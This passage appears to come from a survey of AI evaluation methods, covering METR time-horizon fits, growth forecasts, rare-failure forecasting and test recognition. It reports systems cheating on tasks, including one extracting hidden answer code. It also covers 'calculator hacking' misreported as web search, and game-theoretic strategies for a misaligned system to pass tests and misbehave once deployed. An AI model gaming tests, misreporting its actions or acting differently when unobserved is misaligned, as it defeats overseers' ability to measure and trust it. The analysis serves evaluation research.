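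p(q-horizon) = q

This makes the time horizon a model-free target quantity, provided that the population of tasks is specified and the success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer. Without a steady fall, several task lengths could have the same success rate.

METR has not fully met the second condition. When it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR mostly attributes such changes to the new tasks and to chance, and acknowledges that it updated the suite without rigid selection criteria. It thinks the new suite is better and probably measures a slightly different quantity. Fitting a different curve cannot settle which quantity is the right one to measure.

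Nguyen and Fithian then look for a better estimate of p(t) on the current suite, using 26 AI systems. Their baseline is the logistic model with a common slope. Their Model 1 replaces the logarithm of length with a flexible rising curve f (a monotone spline), which is the same for every system:

success probability = logistic(ability − β · f(log₂ t))

Model 2 is a fuller item response model. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of f(log₂ t), an effect of the task's family and an effect of the task itself. It also allows for overdispersion, which is considerable here. The baseline predicts that about 60% of sets of attempts will be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Nguyen and Fithian get p(t) from Model 2 by averaging over the difficulties that a new task of length t might have.

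The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. The baseline can't represent this, because it makes difficulty rise by the same amount with every doubling of task length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out families, divided into five groups. They used four scores, namely the log score, the Brier score and the elementary scores from Murphy diagrams near thresholds of 50% and 80%. They computed each score under three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 combinations. An elementary score depends on the fitted model only through its horizons near the score's threshold, so it tests those horizons directly. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 combinations, and the baseline had beaten METR's original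 model on 11.

Barry had also tried splines, fitting a separate one to each system, and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate a single f from all 26 systems together, which needs far fewer parameters.

Most of the improvement comes from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the difference in scores is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems the three fitted curves nearly coincide. The result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the relationship between task length and difficulty, but it hardly changes the estimates for current systems.

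### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task length, makes the first increase much easier. Suppose that difficulty rises by only half a unit between 2 and 30 minutes, but by one unit with each doubling of length elsewhere. Improving by half a unit would then raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, a factor of 15. The same improvement elsewhere would multiply its horizon by 1.4.

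Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for spotting such problems. The **time-to-difficulty conversion plot** shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, with the curve f drawn through the points. Human time is a good guide to difficulty only where f is steep compared with the scatter of the points. If the steepness of f changes across the plot, equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal improvements.

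The **conditional success plot** has one line for each of several task lengths, such as 4 minutes or 4 hours, showing each AI system's chance of success at that length by release date. If the lines are well apart, length predicts success. Under Model 2, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so a system whose horizon reaches 15 minutes differs little from one at 4 minutes on tasks of any length. The baseline spaces its lines by the logarithm of length whatever the data, so a plot of its predictions would hide this problem.

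This affects how people interpret past AI progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Much of that tenfold increase lies in the flat stretch, where horizons rise easily.

METR's chart may still be a good picture of general ability at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability from Model 2 directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. The straight-line model depends on results from the whole suite, so a local flat stretch has little effect on it.

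Nguyen and Fithian also make assumptions that the two plots don't test: that the tasks represent real work, that one ability per model and one difficulty per task are enough, and that the human completion times have a consistent meaning.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

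Because of this spread, the 80% horizon could mean either the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty or the length at which it does so on a task picked at random. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 on typical tasks. Suppose also that, at every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks one-fifth their length, and a third are as hard as typical tasks five times their length.

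| Task length | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 hours | 97% | 87% | 56% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 95% | 80% | 44% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 83% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is 3 hours by the first meaning and 1.9 hours by the second. A wider spread would increase this gap. At 50%, both meanings give the same horizon because the easy and hard tasks balance.

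A user who doesn't know in advance which tasks will be hard needs the second figure, which is also the one Nguyen and Fithian's definition gives. METR's logistic model is fairly close to it because the model has no term for a task's own difficulty. METR fits the curve to all attempts at a given length together, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the slope flatter. An analyst who adds such a term gets a steeper curve for typical tasks, and has to average over the difficulties before comparing the result with METR's.

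Kwa points out a weakness in METR's 80% figures, which is that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. If a new AI system matches its predecessor on short tasks and does better on very long ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the system's 80% horizon may fall even though it does no worse at any length. For horizons at high success rates, he recommends fitting a monotone spline if there are enough tasks. He estimates that METR would need about 300 very diverse tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, which is more than its whole suite now contains.

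### Growth curves and forecasts

To describe progress over time, METR fits a second model, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons by release date. This represents exponential growth. Over the whole period since 2019, METR found a doubling time of 196 days with both the old suite and a combination of the old and new ones. For shorter periods the estimate depends on the suite:

| AI systems released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
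|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent doubling times are shorter under both task suites, which suggests that growth has sped up. It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration is real, because the most recent horizons depend on the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human times.

A forecast also needs a growth curve, and curves that fit the past about equally well can have very different futures. Suppose that three years of data end with a horizon of 12 hours on a straight trend that doubles every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. In a second scenario, the rate rises steadily over the three years from 1.9 to 3.7 doublings a year, and in a third it falls from 3.7 to 1.9. When fitted to the same data, these two curves never depart from the straight trend by more than a factor of 1.4. That is small compared with the usual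 error bars of about a factor of 2 on each horizon. After three more years, they predict:

| Growth rate | Horizon after three more years |
|---|---|
| Falling | 68 hours |
| Constant | About 3,900 hours, or two working years |
| Rising | About 230,000 hours, or over a century of work |

An evaluator who compared the three models by their fit to past data might find that one fits slightly better, but that would not be a good reason to choose between forecasts of a fortnight and a century. Forecasters face this problem in practice. Kwa notes that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each further doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

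In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025, and estimated that the curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

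That comparison is less favourable to the S-curve than it looks. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons, while METR minimised them in the logarithms of the horizons, so each curve fits better on the measure used to fit it. On METR's old suite, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squares in minutes. Doubling the estimate for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The S-curve could therefore fit the last few systems well even if it fitted the earlier ones poorly. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair, and that they want to offer a plausible alternative to METR's forecast.

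Later estimates count against this particular curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which for this curve is around June 2025. AI systems released around then had horizons of less than two hours on the old suite, so the curve would level off below four hours. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8 hours on the old suite) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours on the new one) are both higher, though their intervals are wide.

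In Ge and colleagues' second model, horizons are the product of two S-curves, one for basic abilities and one for the gains from training systems to reason. The reasoning curve is steepest in June 2026. The model diverges from METR's exponential only after early July 2026, so results up to the spring of 2026 could not have distinguished the two models.

METR generally responds to logistic trends by saying that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. It adds that the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling and to doubt that the horizons alone could rule out a ceiling.

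Other kinds of data may help more than fitting another curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), for example, compares forecasts with records of AI use inside OpenAI. In those records, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### How the scoring of cheating changed one horizon

All the analyses so far assume that the record of successes and failures is correct. METR (2026) found that it could not assume this in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, because the system cheated on some attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The system's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public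 AI system METR had tested with its standard agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ by a factor of at least 24, while the choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The effect is so large because many of the affected tasks are long. Once a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the horizon has to be extrapolated from the curve. With a slope of 0.6, a success rate of 80% on 24-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of 242 hours, about eight times the length of the longest task in the suite.

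The three treatments also measure different things. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is right for a claim about how often the system completes the task as instructed. It may understate what the system can do, because an agent that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the task without one. Discarding the attempts assumes that the system would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to get a passing mark by any means, which may interest someone worried about hacking but is little evidence of skill at software engineering.

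METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the system was not far beyond its rivals. Since the three treatments only reinterpret existing evidence, an evaluator could also close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to get new evidence.

### After the suite ran out of long tasks

METR now states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR tested it on five other tasks, including a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model.

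In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update of METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but when AI systems had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

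Adding longer tasks should make the horizons of the strongest systems depend less on the tail of a fitted curve. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, and there may be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours. Their conversion plot could show one if enough of the new tasks have reliable human times.

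### Conclusions that survive the refits

| Conclusion | Effect of changing the assumptions |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can do far longer tasks than GPT-4 could | Holds. Even the nearest ends of their intervals, 6.9 minutes and 5.3 hours, are a factor of 46 apart |
| Horizons on METR's tasks grew quickly up to early 2026 | Holds. Doubling times range from about three to seven months, depending on the period and the suite |
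| Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours | Fails as an exact figure. Reasonable refits give values from about 5 to 12 hours, and counting failed human attempts would raise them |
| One new system is slightly ahead of another | Fails unless the gap is large compared with the effects of task selection |
| A system succeeds 80% of the time up to a given length | Weak. The length can double under another curve |
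| Equal multiples of the horizon are equal improvements | Fails between 2 and 30 minutes, and is untested beyond 30 hours |
| Horizons will reach a month or a year by a given date | Depends almost entirely on the assumed growth curve |
| GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about 11 hours | Depends on counting cheating as failure |

Someone deciding whether to give an AI system a certain kind of work may need only its success rate on tasks of about that length, not its time horizon. For Opus 4.6, the curves fitted with and without its failures on short tasks give success rates of 82% and 89% for 1-hour tasks, 63% and 64% for 5-hour tasks, and 40% and 28% for 24-hour tasks. The 50% horizons from the two curves differ by three hours, but a user with 5-hour tasks would make the same decision with either curve.

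## From tested behaviour to untested conditions

A measured success rate on 5-hour tasks helps a user only if her own tasks, tools and instructions resemble the ones in the test. She can't find out whether they do by repeating the test, because two AI systems can behave identically on every test and differently elsewhere.

### The look-up table

A program could consist of a table listing every prompt in a biology test next to a correct answer. An evaluator who saw only prompts and answers would conclude that the program knows biology, although it can't answer any other question. A second program could give useless answers to the test's prompts and pass all others to a very capable system. The evaluator would conclude that this program knows no biology. Repeating the test would not expose either program, and if she added questions, a program with a longer table would produce the same answers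 as those recorded in the longer test.

Nobody builds AI systems like this, and every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes some structure, in medicine as much as in AI. But the evaluator still has to say which structure she assumes. Writing her questions after the system's training has ended lets her rule out a literal table, but it doesn't rule out a system that handles the kinds of prompt in her test differently from other kinds.

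If an evaluator can assume that her prompts are a random sample of real use, drawn after the system is finished, she can bound the system's failure rate however it works internally, even if it is a lookup table. When she can't sample this way, she has to assume something about the system instead, for example that it acts on a consistent picture of how the world works.

### An agent with a hidden world model

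*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an evaluator gains from assuming that an agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always takes the decision with the highest expected payoff according to it. The agent is "grounded" if its world model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the tested environment. The evaluator can't see the world model, but she knows the payoff, and so the agent's goal, which removes the ambiguity between goals and planners. She also has unlimited data on what follows from each decision. Few real evaluators have this much information.

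In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients as possible recover. In the tests, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The system is then put to work on patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the test data and disagree about these new patients:

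| Patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Tests, patients with healthy blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| With the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either world model chooses treatment 1 in the tests. For the new patients, an agent with the first model would still choose treatment 1, but an agent with the second would choose treatment 0.

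The evaluator can still limit how strongly the agent prefers one treatment. Take the "gap" to be the recovery rate that the agent expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, the tests fix both rates. They add 0.40 to the recovery rate under treatment 1 and 0.20 under treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond with healthy blood pressure. At one extreme, they all recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, and at the other extreme the reverse is true:

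lowest gap = (0.40 − 0.20) − 0.60 = −0.40

highest gap = (0.40 − 0.20) + 0.60 = +0.80

The range includes zero, so the evaluator can't rule out either choice. Testing a larger share of patients with healthy blood pressure would narrow the range, but more runs of the same tests would not, because these figures already assume unlimited data. If these patients made up a share s of the tests, with the same recovery rates, the lowest gap would be 1.5s − 1. Once s exceeded two-thirds, the evaluator could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

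The range widens when the evaluator assumes less about the agent:

| What the evaluator assumes | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, known payoff | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| World model's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy, which at least 90% of recoveries satisfy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| Agent knows that blood pressure now works differently, but not how | −1 | 1 |

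Bellot and colleagues found the second row by random search, which tends to miss the extremes. By their definition, the exact limits are −0.60 and 0.90. In the last row, the tests provide no information about the agent's choice.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about the causes at work. Suppose patients with healthy blood pressure are otherwise like the rest. The new patients would then recover 100% of the time with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, and an agent that knew this would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the patients are alike only after accounting for a third variable that the evaluator has measured.

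All these limits describe the worst case over every world model that fits the data, including some that a doctor would find absurd. An evaluator can often reasonably rule those out, but doing so relies on medical knowledge and assumes that the agent shares it.

### A record with no failures

Many safety claims rest on tests in which the system never failed. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in deployment is below about 0.1%, provided that deployment resembles the tests.

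Now suppose that 1% of deployment is a kind of situation that the tests never included, and that the system fails half the time in it. The overall rate is then at least 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%, five times the supposed limit. If s is the untested share and the evaluator knows nothing about it, the most she can claim is

highest failure rate = (1 − s) · limit from the tests + s

| Clean runs | Limit for tested situations | Limit for deployment, 1% untested |
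|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Testing beyond a few thousand runs hardly changes the last column. The first limit, like error bars, can also be too small if the runs repeat the same prompts. For example, if a system either always or never fails on a given prompt, the correct limit for ten runs on each of 300 prompts is 1%.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give an example of what they call a naive safety case, which infers that a system is safe from a clean test record. An evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a coding system is "misaligned". The evaluator assumes that a misaligned system would insert a security flaw in 1% of runs and that an aligned system never would. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is misaligned is below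 1 in 20,000.

This is a posterior probability over two candidates, and like all such probabilities it is weak in the M-open setting, where the true model is not among the candidates. A system that inserts flaws only under untested conditions fits neither candidate, and the clean record is no evidence against it. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

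### Forecasting failures that the tests were too small to show

Even when the tests do resemble deployment, a limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do better by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

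score = −log(−log p)

They then assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the few shapes that extreme values of many distributions approach. For high scores, this means that

log(share of prompts above a score) = a · score + b

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In terms of probabilities, −log of the highest p among n prompts shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 1 in 10^2.7, or about 1 in 460. For 100,000 prompts it is about 1 in 60.

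Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared the result with larger sets of 10,000 or more. For most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful output, which they could calculate directly without waiting for it to occur. Their baseline fits a log-normal curve to all the probabilities instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten:

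| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability fell within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These misses concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

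In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say that they did not study shifts between the two. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that almost always causes a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of that kind. The ten highest scores will then not reflect it, and the line can forecast only failures that belong to the same tail as those scores.

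Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages instead of extending a curve. At each stage they keep the most severe cases and generate similar prompts, then they multiply the shares kept to estimate how likely a failure is. If three stages each keep the top 10% and half the cases in the next stage cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5 = 0.05%. They estimated the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built by turning random numbers into text, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

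### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode while they ran. No number of laboratory tests would have revealed how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes the same measurement problem, whether or not it does so intentionally, because its test results and deployment results come from different distributions.

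Kovařík and colleagues use simple games to work out when testing still helps. A misaligned system faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. It gains one point for every real task on which it misbehaves. If it always knows which is which, it passes every test and misbehaves on every real task. If it can never tell, it has to use one misbehaviour rate p throughout, and maximises

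(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · 10,000 · p

The best rate is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, the system has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, misbehaves about 10 times in deployment. The tests catch it more often than not and limit the damage if they miss it.

In a third version, the system sometimes sees an unmistakable clue that it is in a test or in deployment. If such clues are common in deployment, their absence suggests a test. The system's best policy may then be to behave well until a clue shows that it is in deployment, in which case adding tests doesn't raise the chance of catching it. If clues are common in tests and rare in deployment, their absence suggests deployment. The system may then misbehave in tests without a clue, so running more tests raises the chance of catching it.

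Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating a result about a game as a result about the world. In their second game, a system that passed a million tests would misbehave only about 0.01 times in deployment. But a real system might cause harm that the evaluator doesn't notice, or might sometimes be certain that it is in deployment. The games are more useful for finding the assumptions in a safety argument than for estimating how often a real system will misbehave.

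In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 current AI systems 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from deployment. The systems' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The results depend on the method. Using a fixed set of questions instead of questions chosen for each system lowered the AUC by up to 0.08, and the identity of the AI system that wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for 11% of the variance in the ratings.

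*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found a much sharper contrast. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

Suppose the agent in the running example takes the shortcut 2% of the time on prompts that look like tests and 30% on prompts that don't. If 99% of test prompts and 5% of real ones look like tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.3%, while the rate in deployment will be 28.6%. This example assumes that recognising a test changes behaviour that much, but the measurements above show only that systems can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* explicitly leaves out whether they act on that recognition. *Xeno-Interpretability*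 (2026) cites experiments in which detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it vary partly independently.

Developers now report whether a new AI system recognises that it is being tested in its system card, the document that accompanies its release. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier systems, and that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant recognition but does not always put it into words.

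A test can be valid even if the AI system often suspects that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a real dangerous task may also look like a test. If the same tasks occur in deployment, the system will be suspicious there too, and the test stays representative. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the rates of suspicion in tests and in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for an AI system called Beam, which mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as on deployment prompts. The exception was a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards. The report adds that a system that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it.

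### Comparing the responses

An evaluator can respond to these problems in several ways. The table applies four of them to the earlier case, where the system fails half the time in an untested 1% of deployment.

| Response | Effect in this case | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the conditions on purpose | Finds the failures if the evaluator thinks of this kind of situation | Her variations cover what matters |
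| Sample from deployment | 3,000 random conversations would include about 30 such situations and 15 failures | Future use resembles past use |
| Report a bound | Raises the stated limit from 0.1% to 1.1% | Someone can judge the untested share |
| Examine the system's internals | Helps if the failures have a recognisable internal sign | The sign means the same outside the test |

Varying the conditions can reveal differences between systems with similar benchmark scores. Cherep and colleagues describe research on simulated walking robots in which a simple rhythmic controller did about as well as learned ones on standard benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working because it didn't use the sensors. An evaluator can study test recognition in the same way. She keeps the task fixed, adds or removes features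 that make it look like a test, and compares the shortcut rates. This directly measures how recognition affects behaviour, at least for the features she knows about.

**Sampling from deployment** lets an evaluator test a system without inventing the situations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased system write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate in deployment. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.2 also classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

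The method was most useful when rates of misbehaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous system, but it was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", where the system uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2.

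Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator can reduce this source of error with better engineering. In a later experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues gave a second AI system the original files and records so it could imitate the tools' responses. After that, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones.

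A million sampled conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and old conversations can't contain uses that only a new ability makes possible. Outside researchers lack access to the data, and with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for rough comparisons.

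Reporting an upper bound on the failure rate doesn't uncover any failures, but it keeps a clean test record from looking stronger than it is. It also helps the evaluator decide what to test next. With 3,000 clean runs and 1% of deployment untested, over 90% of the 1.1% bound comes from the untested part, so she should test new situations before repeating old ones. However, the untested share is itself uncertain. A reader who thinks 5% of deployment is unlike the tests gets a bound of 5.1% from the same record, and the record can't show which estimate is right.

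**Evidence from internals** could in principle distinguish systems that behave identically. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six AI systems, and in all six they distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with AUCs above 0.7. Such a classifier might respond only to differences in format that don't affect behaviour, so researchers also alter the internal activity and observe how behaviour changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signals of test recognition modestly increased some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. This may mean that the system behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the system spots misuse, in which case the same suspicion would help it spot misuse in deployment.

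Internal measures also miss things. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for single turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests:

| Sign that the system suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Stated in words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear internal signal | 9.4% |
| None | 83.0% |

The system mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal measure flagged about six times as many. But the internal measure clearly flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the system mentioned a test, so an evaluator who relied on either measure alone would underestimate how often the system recognises a test. For now, internal signals seem most useful for choosing which features of a test to vary next, because the evaluator can then check how those changes affect what the system does.
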